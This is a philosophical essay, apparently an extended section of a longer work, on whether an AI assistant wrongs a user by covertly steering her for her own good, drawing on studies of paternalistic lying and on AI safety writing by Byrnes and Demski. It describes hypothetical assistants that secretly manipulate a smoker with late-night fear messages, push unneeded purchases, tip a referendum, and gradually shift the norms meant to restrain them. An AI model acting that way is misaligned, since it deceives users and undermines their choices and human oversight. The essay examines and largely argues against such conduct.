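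But ability is not the same as power. A brilliant assistant may have little power over a user who can easily replace it, especially if independent inspectors can examine its instructions and records. A husband of ordinary intelligence has a great deal of power over his wife if law and custom let him control her money. A gap in ability still matters because it tends to defeat the usual checks on power, above all the user's ability to notice that something is wrong and leave. Inspectors would need their own tools to keep up with the assistant.

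### One system and millions of users

One company's assistant might steer millions of people the same way, whereas a meddling friend steers only a handful, whose other friends pull them in other directions. *Paternalism at a Distance* argues that the state has an advantage over individuals as a paternalist because general laws single nobody out. They carry less risk of stigma and avoid a troubling dynamic between the paternalist and the person steered. An assistant that tailors its messages to each user lacks this advantage, though it reaches as many people as a law does. Unlike a law, the steering may also be secret, and nobody votes on it.

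Some of the problems with one assistant steering many people are welfare costs. It may repeat the same mistakes with all its users, and if it steers them all towards the same sort of life, they have fewer examples of other ways to live to learn from. Benn and Lazar describe how Amazon nudges shoppers towards products with its Prime badge. Each shopper may benefit, but their combined purchases help drive competitors out of business. A welfarist can object to all of this, but would withdraw the objection if the assistant made no mistakes and the side effects were good.

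Benevolent steering could still decide a public vote, even if it was unlikely to change any one person's mind. Suppose a country holds a referendum on a cigarette tax, and the assistant covertly steers people towards voting yes because the tax would make them healthier. Twenty million people vote, and just over half of them initially intend to vote no. The assistant talks to all of these no voters and has a 1 in 100 chance of changing each one's mind. About 100,000 people switch sides, which moves the margin by 200,000 votes, or one percentage point. That could decide a close result.

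Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They worry less about the outcome than about a few people having the means to produce it. Even if the tax passed and everyone was healthier, the voters as a group could complain that a company had decided a question that was theirs to settle. A friend who persuaded one voter would have no comparable power over the result.

Distrust makes life worse and also damages a society's ability to govern itself, which Benn and Lazar think is valuable apart from anyone's well-being. They compare the situation to suspecting that some fellow citizens are robots under someone else's control. People who believed that would have little reason to listen to each other, even if the controller had influenced hardly anyone.

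Making the assistant more benevolent doesn't solve these problems. Benn and Lazar consider asking the platforms to promote information that is good for people whether they want it or not. They expect this to give a few unaccountable companies even more power, and they think giving governments the same access would be worse. Individual consent doesn't solve the problem either. The woman can agree to receive photographs of her daughter, but she can't consent for everyone else to the company's influence over a referendum.

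### The terms between a user and an assistant

Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and those terms vary. A boxing coach may taunt a fighter to make him angry enough to train, but it would be wrong for his doctor to taunt him into having an operation. If she is right, both the insult and the misuse of power depend on the relationship, and it is hard to say what relationship an AI assistant has with its user.

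If the AI is a tool, it should not pursue aims for her that she didn't set. If it is more like a doctor, it should care about her health, but it should give her the facts and let her decide. A friend has more room for tact and even a little scheming, but she can usually do the same to a friend. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines assistance in a way that suits the word "assistant", as supporting a person's ability to choose what matters to her own idea of a good life. The paper treats domination as the opposite and defines it more narrowly than Pettit does, as shaping someone's conduct to advance one's own goals without regard for hers. Selling her the air purifier would count as domination. The secret messages probably would not, since quitting was her goal too, though they did little to support her ability to choose.

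Greenspan's view works best where long custom has settled the terms or both sides helped set them. AI assistants are too new for such customs to have developed, and the company writes the contract and any published rules for the assistant's behaviour. Even well-understood terms can be bad. In many societies the terms of marriage once let a husband manage his wife's affairs for her own good, and Pettit would say he dominated her because everyone accepted his power. So we have to ask whether the user could refuse the terms and whether anyone could enforce them against the company, as well as whether the assistant kept to them.

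In version C the assistant probably broke even the terms the woman had reason to expect. Someone who uses a product that answers questions and carries out requests would not ordinarily expect it to influence them secretly. If she had instead signed up for a coaching service that warned her it would time its messages for effect and play on her fears, the same late-night messages would have kept to the terms. If she could also cancel whenever she liked, she would have little reason to complain about the service's power.

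## Whether a person can be wronged by influence that does them good

The woman in version C never signed up for a coaching service, but the messages she received without warning did her good. Of the four views, only the one that judges by welfare alone rules out any complaint from her. Philosophers who think an act can wrong someone without harming her usually argue from cases that don't involve manipulation, and some of those cases are much more relevant to hers than others.

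### Wrongs that do no harm

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into a stranger's house while she is at work. He naps in her bed, on his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves before she gets home. She never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks he wronged her, although she is no worse off in any respect. So it seems a person can have a justified complaint about something that didn't harm her and that she never noticed. But the case differs from manipulation because the intruder doesn't influence her thoughts, and he breaks a rule about property that everyone already accepts. Gibert could use the nap as an example for the rights view.

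Secret voyeurism is a closer comparison. Suppose a landlord watches a tenant in the shower through a hidden camera, shows nobody and never gets caught. His method, like the assistant's, depends on her not knowing, but he uses her for his own pleasure, which the assistant doesn't do. To remove that difference, suppose a son hides a camera in his elderly father's flat, only to check for falls, and one night it saves the father's life. The father would probably forgive him, but he might still ask why his son hadn't told him. His complaint is much weaker than the tenant's, which suggests that a good motive and a real benefit reduce this sort of wrong without necessarily removing it.

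The victim gains nothing in either of the first two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of James Woodward's in which the victim does gain. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a flight because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right against racial discrimination. This shows that a later benefit does not by itself cancel a wrong. It shows less about version C, because the agent did not know that the plane would crash. A welfarist who judges acts by their foreseeable effects can condemn the refusal too. If the agent had known about the crash, failed to convince Smith and then falsely told him that the flight was full, most of us would think that Smith should thank him.

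The police officers in Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* resemble the assistant more closely than the ticket agent does. They tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was painful and horrible. They mean well, they influence her beliefs, and she may never learn the truth. People disagree about whether they wrong her. This is a problem for arguing from the nap to version C, because people agree less as the cases become more like beneficial manipulation. The nap is good evidence that harmless wrongs exist, but it takes a separate argument to show that helpful manipulation is one of them.

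Derek Parfit doubted that an act violates a person's right in any way that matters if she doesn't regret the act. If we can see in advance that respecting a right wouldn't benefit its holder, perhaps we may treat her as having waived it. The encyclopedia compares this to a surgeon performing urgent heart surgery on an unconscious patient. But the surgeon has to guess what his patient would say because he can't ask, while the assistant talked to the woman every day and could have asked her. David Velleman also denies that being glad of an outcome waives a right. He was writing about children born into bad circumstances, who may be glad to be alive and still have a complaint against their parents for putting them there.

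Hurley and Weinberg argue in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that there is a more basic problem for any theory on which all reasons are reasons to bring about the best state of affairs. On such a theory, an act can make the world worse, but the theory can't account for the sense that the act wronged someone in particular. The intruder owes an apology to the owner of the bed, not to the world in general. A welfarist could try to explain this intuition away by replying that the owner is the one the intruder put at risk.

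### Explaining the intuition away

We can test these attempts on a version of the smoker's story in which the choice of method makes no difference to anyone's welfare. Suppose that evidence and secret messages would each get her to quit on the same day and without distress, that she would never learn which method the assistant had used, and that neither method would affect anyone else. On the welfare-only view, the assistant has no reason to prefer either method, but most people would want it to use the evidence.

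Risk can't fully explain their judgment, although perhaps they are still responding to a risk that the story excludes. Real intruders break things or frighten owners who come home early. But a careful driver who passes the house probably puts the owner in more danger than the man with the clean sheets does, and the driver doesn't wrong her. Similarly, if both of the assistant's methods carried the same small risk, say one chance in a thousand of a panic attack, the evidence would still seem the better choice.

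The appeal to risk works much better for assistants that people might actually use, because a calculation of expected welfare can include the assistants' mistakes and the resulting loss of trust. Welfarists will therefore object to many of the same assistants as people who think an act can be wrong without doing harm.

Another suggestion is that we are judging character. A man who naps in strangers' beds will probably do something worse before long, and the ticket agent is a racist whether or not the plane crashes. To test this on the smoker, we need an influence with no character behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps those that most increase some targeted behaviour. Without intending anything, it could settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Suppose such a program arrived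 at the late-night messages, and its makers deleted it on the day the smoker quit. My guess is that much of the objection would disappear, though she might still dislike having quit that way.

So character may explain much of the reaction to version C, but it is less clear that this helps the welfarist. If secret steering reveals a bad trait only because people with that trait go on to do harm, a reliably kind assistant doesn't have the trait. If the trait is bad because it shows no regard for what is hers to decide, the explanation assumes the wrong it was supposed to explain away. Evidence about character is still unusually important with a real assistant, because a system that secretly steers its many users away from cigarettes may also steer them on other matters.

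The last attempt appeals to moral training. Parents teach children firm rules because children can't be trusted with exceptions. The feelings that go with those rules, which Hare wanted adults to keep, arise even in an invented case where breaking the rule does no harm. This may be true, but people also learned from their parents that it is good when lives go well, and welfarists don't think that discredits the idea. They need to show that training distorts one judgement and not the other. The explanation also applies only to invented cases. The training was for ordinary life, so by the welfarist's own account people should trust their dislike of secret steering when a real assistant does it.

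If training had left people with an indiscriminate dislike of deception, we would also expect them to hesitate to approve of even an obviously beneficial lie. Psychologists have tested whether they do.

### How people judge lies meant to help

Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are Liars Ethical?*, asked people to judge a player in a game. A computer shows a number to a Sender, who tells a Receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The Receiver then picks a number. If the Receiver picks the one the computer showed, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. Otherwise the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver $1. A lie therefore costs the Sender 25 cents and will probably gain the Receiver a dollar. On a seven-point scale of moral character, the 196 participants gave Senders who lied an average of 5.03 and Senders who told the truth an average of 4.30.

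That comparison was between a generous lie and a selfish truth. In a second experiment, with 211 people, honesty was the generous choice for some Senders and the selfish choice for others. Selfish intentions lowered the average rating from 5.21 to 3.71, and lying lowered it from 4.98 to 3.97. The penalty for lying did not differ reliably between generous and selfish Senders. People rated generous liars above selfish truth-tellers, but they rated Senders who were both generous and honest higher still.

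A third experiment, with 269 people, included lies that made no difference to anyone's payment. Participants judged these lies immoral but approved of lies that helped the Receiver. This is roughly how people would respond if they thought lying was pro tanto wrong and that quite a small benefit could outweigh the wrong. It also counts against the idea that people have a blunt, trained dislike of lying, since participants made an exception when they saw a reason for one.

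In the second experiment, the computer sometimes switched the Sender's message, so that a lie meant to help the Receiver earned the Receiver nothing. This did not affect the ratings. People who judge this way are not judging by results alone, although a welfarist can say that good intentions are the best available guide to how someone will behave next time.

An extra dollar is good for almost anyone, but most people who deceive someone for that person's own good have to guess what would be good for them. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) call lies based on such guesses paternalistic, and studied them in seven experiments with 2,260 people. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) gives the full results. The participants, who were the ones deceived, believed that another person had told them how a coin had landed. They then learned whether the report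 was true and how it had changed the lottery they would enter. Some lies gave them a second ticket for the same prize. Others replaced the prize with another that people in a pilot study had found about equally attractive.

| What the lie did | People in the experiment | Rating of honest sender | Rating of lying sender | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped a safer gamble for a riskier one, or the reverse | 192 (both gamble rows) | 4.94 | 3.62 | 1.20 |
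| Won a second ticket for the same gamble | | 3.99 | 4.54 | 0.39 |
| Swapped a Whole Foods gift card for a McDonald's one, or the reverse | 189 | 5.26 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Swapped $10 today for $30 in three months, or the reverse | 534 (both cash rows) | 5.40 | 3.67 | 1.40 |
| Won a second ticket for the same cash prize | | 4.50 | 4.70 | No reliable difference |

The effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention anything above 0.8 is large, so the penalties for swapping prizes were very large. The small advantage for lies that won a second ticket was not statistically reliable in either experiment.

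In the experiment with cash prizes, people also said how far the sender had violated their autonomy. They thought a lie violated it if the lie swapped their prize, but not if it won them a second ticket. This is awkward for the agency view, at least as an account of what people ordinarily resent, because both lies planted a false belief about the coin in exactly the same way. A defender of the view could say that the choice between $10 now and $30 later was the participant's to make, while nobody needs to deliberate about whether two tickets are better than one. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the complaint about who made the decision rather than what the lie did to the participant's reasoning, which brings it closer to Shiffrin's objection to paternalism.

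People still resented the lie when they got the better prize. In another experiment, 223 people said in advance which prize they would prefer. Those who got it were more satisfied than those who didn't (d = 0.96), and those who heard the truth were more satisfied than those who heard a lie (d = 0.54). The lie reduced satisfaction by about the same amount whether or not people got the prize they wanted. A welfarist can count that loss as a harm of lying, but it arose only because the experimenters revealed the lie.

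When 528 people could fine a sender by taking money from the sender's possible $10 bonus, they took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. Some senders had added a note that said, "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The note improved people's opinion of a liar's character but didn't reduce the fine.

Lupoli and colleagues used a story fairly close to the smoker's. You are trying to lose weight, and your friend Jill tells you that her favourite dish at a restaurant is the salad, when it is the double cheeseburger. Across this story and two others, 388 people thought better of the liar if the liar had already discussed with the other person what that person wanted (4.54 against 3.99, d = 0.83). The woman in version C wanted to quit smoking, and the assistant knew it, so people would probably resent the secret messages less than an attempt to steer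 her out of a job she had never talked of leaving. Jill lied, though, while the assistant sent true messages at a calculated hour. People might judge that more leniently or fail to notice it.

### When people want to be deceived

*Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) found that people approve of deception, and want to be deceived themselves, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. According to Chicago Booth, the research found that people thought it more acceptable to lie to someone who was emotionally fragile, close to death or likely to be confused by the truth, and to help someone save face in public or concentrate on something important. They were also more tolerant of lies about trivial things, matters of opinion and situations that the other person could do nothing about.

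The police officers' lie to the widow fits that list well, because she can't change how her husband died. But the smoker's health is not trivial, whether she smokes is up to her, and she could act on the truth about the assistant's methods by asking it to stop. Unless she is unusually fragile, the standards people apply to each other's kind lies do little to excuse the assistant.

People also tend to favour honesty as a general policy, even though they approve of many individual lies. Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2024) attribute this to people thinking it more important to avoid harmful lies than to allow helpful ones. This reasoning is close to the welfarist case for a firm rule against manipulation, and it suggests that ordinary people can hold a strict rule without thinking that every breach wrongs someone.

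Trust seems to divide in a similar way. Levine and Schweitzer (2015) found in four studies that people became more willing to hand money to someone who had told a helpful lie. Lupoli notes that the same research found that people trusted the liar's integrity less. A user who discovered what the assistant had done might likewise still believe that it wished her well but doubt what it told her, which is a serious drawback in an adviser. Lupoli also cites research by David Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found that people's opinions of policies that steer people for their own good depended on whether they trusted the policymaker. If that carries over to AI, the same late-night message might seem kind from a public health service but sinister from a company that sells air purifiers.

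These ratings can't show whether the resentment is warranted. People can resent fair exam results, and a wife whose husband has always managed her affairs may not resent it even if it wrongs her. But a welfarist who explains an intuition away is making a psychological claim, which experiments can test. If people dislike paternalistic lies only because they suspect the liar's motives, the dislike should fade once they know he meant well.

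The last of the seven experiments came close to testing this. In it, 206 people imagined that a government official, a doctor and a financial adviser had each lied to them. Half were also told, by a narrator who knew the liar's private thoughts, that the liar had sincerely tried to do what was best. This raised the liars' average rating only from 3.53 to 3.76, still below the middle of the scale, and participants felt no less strongly that the lies had violated their autonomy. That seems to count against the explanation from character. But when participants rated their agreement that the liar had been trying to do what was best for them, even those who had heard this from the narrator averaged only 4.68 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for the rest. Many of them evidently did not believe the narrator. Welfarists have long suspected that people don't accept what they are told about invented cases,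 and this may also be true of some people who object to a perfectly safe version C.

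## Whether superior ability leaves only outcomes to judge

The people in those experiments judged liars who had no special power to predict people's reactions. Their judgments might not apply to an AI that could foresee how the woman would react to any message. The argument from lost parity starts from that possibility and concludes that only outcomes are left to judge. If the argument succeeds, nobody has grounds to object to the method in version C, and the welfare-only view is the only one left.

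The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supplies most of this argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, though he isn't trying to show that only welfare matters. He is working on an AI with motives loosely modelled on human kindness, which would include a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. He says an AI with only that desire might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, so he wants other motives to restrain it, such as respect for people's preferences and for social norms. He worries that the AI could get around these by gradually changing the preferences and the norms. He looked for a precise definition of manipulation that might help prevent this, but he guesses that no definition exists that would be useful to engineers.

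### The argument in steps

1. People ordinarily think of a person's will as the ultimate source of her choices, with no cause behind it.
2. To manipulate her is to make her do something that traces back to someone else's will instead of her own.
3. In reality, everything she wants and chooses has earlier causes, including her body, her circumstances and what other people tell her.
4. The better an influencer can model her, the more clearly it sees her choices as predictable effects of those causes, its own messages among them.
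5. For an influencer that models her well enough, it therefore makes no sense to say that it is or is not manipulating her.
6. So only the outcomes of its influence remain to judge.

Byrnes illustrates the ordinary idea of manipulation with Bob, who lies to you about what a button does so that you will press it. You press it, but we trace the act back to Bob. Even causes inside the body can seem to take a choice away from us. Byrnes says he might feel slightly "puppeteered" by the hormone his empty stomach releases. He expects an increasingly capable AI to see people much as a programmer sees code, or as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without wondering whether the rocks are expressing themselves.

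The first five steps follow his argument in outline, though he treats the fifth as a matter of degree, saying that the idea of manipulation becomes less coherent as the modelling improves. He does not take the sixth, which would leave him without the barrier he was looking for. A commenter on his post comes closer. The commenter defends the ordinary distinction as a product of evolution, and proposes that if you persuade me of something for my own good, "then it's counsel", whereas if it is bad for me and good for you, it is manipulation. By this definition, the assistant counselled the woman when it secretly frightened her off cigarettes, because the outcome decides what counts as manipulation. The commenter judges outcomes by evolutionary fitness, which is a strange measure of how well someone's life goes.

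### Four claims that are easy to run together

Much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between claims that need quite different support.

| Claim | Where Byrnes stands | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say exactly where persuasion ends and manipulation begins | He argues for this | Only that attempts to define the boundary have failed |
| A very able AI would not let the distinction guide it | He expects this of the kind of AI he studies | An AI's motives depend on its concepts, and it outgrows concepts that fit the world badly |
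| There is no distinction | He suspects there is none that engineers could use | The distinction has no basis except the belief in an uncaused will |
| Only outcomes remain to judge | He wants to prevent an AI from acting this way | Nothing else about an influence, such as secrecy, counts against it |

Philosophers disagreed about how to define manipulation even when all the manipulators they wrote about were human, so the difficulty doesn't come from AI. It also doesn't show that there is nothing to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks influences range from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of something else, with no sharp boundary in between. Similarly, a forty-year-old is clearly an adult even though no sharp boundary separates childhood from adulthood.

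Cohen also thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. An AI that regarded people as one more system to push around, as Byrnes expects, would be operating them that way. So on Cohen's account, a wide gap in ability might well make more of an AI's influence manipulative.

Byrnes makes a more troubling prediction about how such an AI would behave. He compares our picture of free will to the illusion that the moon follows him at night. If he worked at NASA, the illusion would do no harm, because he would ignore it and plan lunar trajectories with physics. An AI that became good at predicting people might likewise plan its conversations with an accurate model of them and stop using our picture of free will, including the idea of manipulation that belongs to it. People who are good at influencing others offer little reassurance, since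 Byrnes says that by and large they take full advantage of their skill and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership.

He does see some hope, because people get a great deal done while thinking in terms of free will, and an early AI might do the same for long enough to get us through the most dangerous period. He limits his argument to AI that works like a brain and offers no opinion about large language models, the technology behind today's assistants. But even if his prediction is correct for every kind of AI, it is only about motives. A swindler who finds the idea of fraud outdated still defrauds people. In the same way, the woman's complaint is no weaker if a very able AI doesn't recognise it, and if the AI would ignore the difference between informing her and manipulating her, someone else has to enforce that difference.

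### Whether the distinction needs an uncaused will

Someone who claims that there is no distinction at all has to assume that the distinction rests only on belief in an uncaused will. Byrnes doesn't assume this. He points out that many ideas from everyday physics are slightly wrong but still correspond to something real, and he spends most of his post looking for a similar replacement for the idea of manipulation. He told a reader that he discussed free will partly to make people take seriously the possibility that no replacement exists.

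Predictability alone does not make a choice any less a person's own. We can be almost certain that an accountant will say that seven and five make twelve, because she reasons well. Byrnes describes the opposite case, in which an AI brainwashes him into wanting as many paperclips as possible. He might pursue them with plans too clever for anyone to predict, but he would still be a victim of brainwashing. Whether a choice is a person's own seems to depend on how they came to believe or want something, and both good and bad ways of forming beliefs can be predictable.

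With a better model of the woman, the assistant could see this difference more clearly. Suppose it can work out what she would have done in thousands of slightly different situations. It finds that if smoking had been nearly harmless, honest evidence would have had little effect on her, because the evidence would have been weak. The late-night messages would have kept much of their effect, since they worked partly because she was tired. These are facts about cause and effect, and they don't depend on her having an uncaused will. An AI that predicted her well would know these facts, which a human friend could only guess at.

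Another reader of Byrnes's post proposes a related test, which is whether someone who knows what the AI wants can predict the result without knowing whom it is talking to. An AI that wanted everyone to choose a future full of pink ponies would tailor its arguments to each person, so that even people who hate horses ended up wanting ponies. When an AI gives counsel, the result depends on what the other person is like. If an assistant gave a thousand smokers nothing but evidence, a man of ninety who loves his pipe might well keep it, but he would quit along with everyone else if the assistant used whatever worked. As the reader accepts, the test is not perfect, since good advice sometimes leads almost everyone to the same answer.

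Several philosophers define manipulation without mentioning how able the manipulator is. Allen Wood looks at how it affects the way the target chooses. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors focus on the influence. Anne Barnhill, whom the encyclopedia quotes, says that manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, against her self-interest. On definitions like these, if the late-night messages would be manipulation coming from the woman's sister, they are still manipulation coming from a far cleverer machine. Version C fits Barnhill's definition even though quitting was good for the woman, because it is enough that the shortcoming is typically against her self-interest, and exaggerated fear usually is.

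Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. If they are right, ability does matter, because a more capable influencer can hide more. But then a wider gap in ability leads to more manipulation, just as the power view holds that it leads to more domination.

Large gaps in ability are also familiar. A parent can predict a four-year-old far better than the child can predict the parent. Yet we can easily tell a parent who explains that an injection will hurt for a moment from one who pretends the trip is for ice cream. The lie may be forgivable, but only because small children reason poorly, not because their parents are clever.

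A defender of the argument can answer that no parent predicts a child perfectly, and that perfect prediction would be different in kind. But on this argument the distinction fades as modelling improves, so it should already have faded a little between parents and small children, and there is no sign that it has.

The argument also treats all causes of a choice alike. It resembles what philosophers of free will call the manipulation argument. If someone reprogrammed nearly all of a person's mental states, most people would say that she no longer had free will. Some philosophers conclude that nobody has free will in a deterministic universe, because living in one is relevantly similar to being reprogrammed. The argument from lost parity uses much the same similarity to argue that manipulation is nothing special. But a manipulator chooses causes to serve an aim, whereas hormones and the weather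 influence choices without any aim. Similarly, the owner of a flooded cellar has a complaint against a neighbour who diverted a stream into it but not against the rain, even though both floods obey the same physics.

### Legitimate changes of mind

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Byrnes is too pessimistic and suggests asking whether a change of mind is legitimate. *Legitimate Deliberation* develops this idea, starting with a definition of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about the weather if, on learning that he puts the chance of rain at 80%, she would expect to put it at 80% too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person endorses her own future opinions in this way. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because people forget what they had for lunch and sometimes get drunk. People sensibly endorse only some of their future opinions, depending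 on how they will form them.

His test separates version A from version C quite well. Suppose the woman learned one morning that the assistant's messages would lead her, by that night, to put her chance of dying within a year at 50%. She would not immediately raise her estimate to 50%. But if she learned that an hour with the medical evidence would leave her expecting to lose ten years of life, she probably would adopt that figure immediately. By her own standards, only the evidence would change her mind legitimately. The test gives a less clear result for her decision to quit, because she already endorses quitting and would distrust only the fear that finally got her to act.

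Demski's test also depends on more than whether people end up satisfied. He observes that many people refuse to try heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not see that change in themselves as legitimate.

None of this depends on how well an AI can predict the woman. Demski accepts that seeing others as agents, at least in one technical sense, is meaningful only from the viewpoint of a mind with limited powers. But the woman has such a viewpoint herself, so the question of whether she could trust her own change of mind would still be meaningful to her even if an AI knew the answer in advance.

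The test needs protection against abuse. *Legitimate Deliberation* warns that an AI that tried to maximise people's endorsement would probably exploit odd cases in which they endorse things they shouldn't. Demski therefore treats legitimacy as an ideal that our endorsements only approximate. He lists many possible signs of legitimacy, including that nobody aimed the reasoning at a particular conclusion and that the relevant people had a chance to object. He expects the full story to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes replies that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not-manipulating", but that it names a complex mixture of desires, and he has no idea how to install it in a brain-like AI. That is a more serious problem for Byrnes than for someone who only wants to know whether the assistant wronged the woman, since courts use words like "reasonable" without an exact definition.

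Seth Herd, another commenter, agrees that there is no sharp line and proposes that people draw one by judgement. They would tell an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases so that they could decide. But the AI might also influence their judgement. Herd's critic in the discussion imagines an AI that leads people towards the pink ponies by small steps. They don't object to any step when it happens, but they would object now if they could see the whole route. Herd answers that if an honest AI that remained open to correction talked you into some future, you must like that future a lot. Herd concedes too much here by treating people's satisfaction with the result as proof that the method was acceptable, which brings back the conclusion that only outcomes matter.

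Herd's proposal would work better if the judgement came from people the AI had not yet influenced. The woman could say before her first conversation which methods she ruled out, or a panel of people who never used the assistant could inspect its records. Either safeguard would probably catch version C, but they would do little good once a whole society had been talking to the same assistant for twenty years. Byrnes fears something similar when he describes an AI that slowly shifts the culture meant to restrain it.

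### Doing without the word

Even if all these replies fail and we stop using the word "manipulation", we could still ask whether the assistant got the woman's agreement and whether it hid its reason for writing to her at eleven at night. We could also ask whether it used what she had told it about her daughter in a way she had not allowed, and whether anyone could have found out and stopped it. These questions have answers however clever the assistant is. Barnhill has argued that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is objectionable. Sophie Gibert also thinks we can answer the important moral questions without a definition. On her view, we would lose very little by dropping the word, since wrongful manipulation was only ever wrong because it infringed some other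 right.

Someone who wants to conclude that only outcomes remain therefore needs further arguments against consent, honesty, rights and accountability. The argument against consent is the most promising. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so we seem to need the idea of manipulation to tell valid consent from invalid. An AI that predicted the woman perfectly might find words that would get her to agree to almost anything. Two readers of Byrnes's post disagree about the effect of consent even between human beings. One thinks that people can consent to manipulation, which then becomes something like guidance or therapy. The other replies that a fair number of people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel they were manipulated.

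An assistant can't always clear itself, then, by pointing out that its user agreed. But we could still ask whether it told her the truth about what she was agreeing to and whether she could change her mind later. Superior ability might even make it easier to apply the hypothetical disclosure test that Dowding and Oprea propose. A human influencer has to guess how the target would react if she knew what was going on, but an AI that could predict the woman's reaction would not have to. If it foresaw that she would be furious, that would already show that it should not be sending the messages without asking her.

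### Whether a perfect predictor can avoid steering

Suppose the assistant foresees exactly how the woman will respond to each thing it could do. If it gives her evidence, she will quit smoking in six months. If it sends the late-night messages, she will quit this week. If it keeps quiet, she will smoke for years. Whatever it does, its choice determines which of these happens. Someone might argue that since the assistant can't avoid steering her, it should steer her toward the outcome that is best for her.

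Defenders of nudges use a weaker form of this argument. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even if she gives both figures, she must give one first. The encyclopedia replies that some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded subway train, but this doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival out of the door. An AI that foresaw everything would weaken the comparison, because it would know how each of its actions would affect people, so none of those effects would be accidental.

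The reply therefore has to distinguish foreseeing an effect from choosing a message in order to produce it. A teacher marking exams may know that one student will lose a scholarship if she gives him a C. She can't avoid affecting the outcome, since refusing to mark the paper would affect it too, but she can still give the paper the mark it has earned. Few people would say that because she affects the outcome either way, she may as well hand out marks so that the scholarship goes to whoever would benefit most.

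When the woman asks how dangerous smoking is, the assistant can likewise foresee that the true answer will frighten her, and give it because it is true. It would have given the same answer if it had expected her to shrug, whereas the assistant in version C would have switched to a different message. When an AI has to present one piece of information first, as with the surgeon's two figures, it could use a fixed or random order so that its predictions don't affect the choice.

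A welfarist may object that this assistant avoids doing wrong itself while the woman goes on smoking. The objection would be fair if the assistant could only stay silent or secretly manipulate her. But it could also tell her that it expects her to smoke for years if they drop the subject, and ask whether she would like help. She could then use its prediction in making her own decision.

### Aiming at understanding

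Byrnes has a good reason not to rely on an AI that doesn't care what people end up thinking. He sees advanced AI's most important job as discovering important truths and explaining them to us, and he doubts that a brain-like AI could explain anything new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. He wants it to resemble "a disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to put them right. Such an AI would choose its words for their effect on what people believe, and because desires depend partly on beliefs, it would often change what people wanted too. Good teachers also aim to change what people think, so the difference between foreseeing an effect and aiming at it can't be all that separates manipulation from good influence.

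One of his readers suggests that an AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for a particular conclusion. If a bias led someone to dismiss an argument he fully understood, the AI would not try to get around the bias. Good teachers often work like this. A philosophy teacher may try five examples to show a student how an argument works, but she has done her job once he can state it accurately, even if he still rejects it. An assistant that aimed only at the woman's understanding would stop once she could explain what smoking was likely to do to her and how much quitting would help. If she then lit a cigarette, it would not keep trying to change her mind, as an assistant that aimed to get her to quit would have reason to do.

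Trying to make someone understand and trying to make them agree often have the same result, since almost anyone who understands a proof will accept the theorem. The results differ when someone understands and still disagrees. The two aims can also require different methods. A frightening message at eleven at night may help the woman quit, but it does little to help her understand the risks.

Deciding what an AI should explain in the first place is harder. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher whose work Byrnes discusses, worries about an AI that would warp his values by telling him a series of facts. It might tell him that a shop was closed, which would only change his plans, but he doesn't want it to tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs in order to change how much he cares about pigs. An AI could give someone a perfect understanding of twenty facts that all support the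 same conclusion. To prevent this, we would have to require it to explain everything relevant to the person's question, including facts against that conclusion. Someone would then have to judge what is relevant, which would bring back some of the vagueness Byrnes complains about.

Another reader objects that a conspiracy theorist may also sincerely want people to understand, and can't tell from the inside that he is wrong. This is true, and an AI could be in the same position. But a conspiracy theorist who will settle for being understood does much less damage than one who wants converts.

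### Whether welfare would survive the argument

The argument's last step discards the concept of manipulation and judges only outcomes, so its defender has to explain why the concepts we use to judge outcomes are any sounder. Responsibility is a difficult case because Byrnes groups it with manipulation, since we hold someone responsible when we trace an event back to that person's free will. An even more capable AI could presumably predict the assistant and the people who built it as well as the assistant predicts the woman. By the same reasoning, it would then make no sense to hold any of them responsible for selling her an air purifier she didn't need. Anyone who wants to blame a company for bad outcomes has to reject the argument before it reaches that conclusion.

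The idea of harm has a related problem, because it depends on a comparison with how things would otherwise have gone. If the assistant determines what happens to the woman whatever it does, that alternative is just another of its options. We can still compare against silence, but that treats doing nothing as special, which is inconsistent with the argument about unavoidable steering.

The concept of welfare may be even more doubtful. Byrnes includes wanting among the ideas that ordinary thought gets wrong, because people imagine that desires have no cause. If a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires, as one theory holds, then welfare depends on an idea as suspect as manipulation. If the woman's wish to decide for herself is merely a predictable effect of her upbringing and her brain, then so is her wish to live to eighty.

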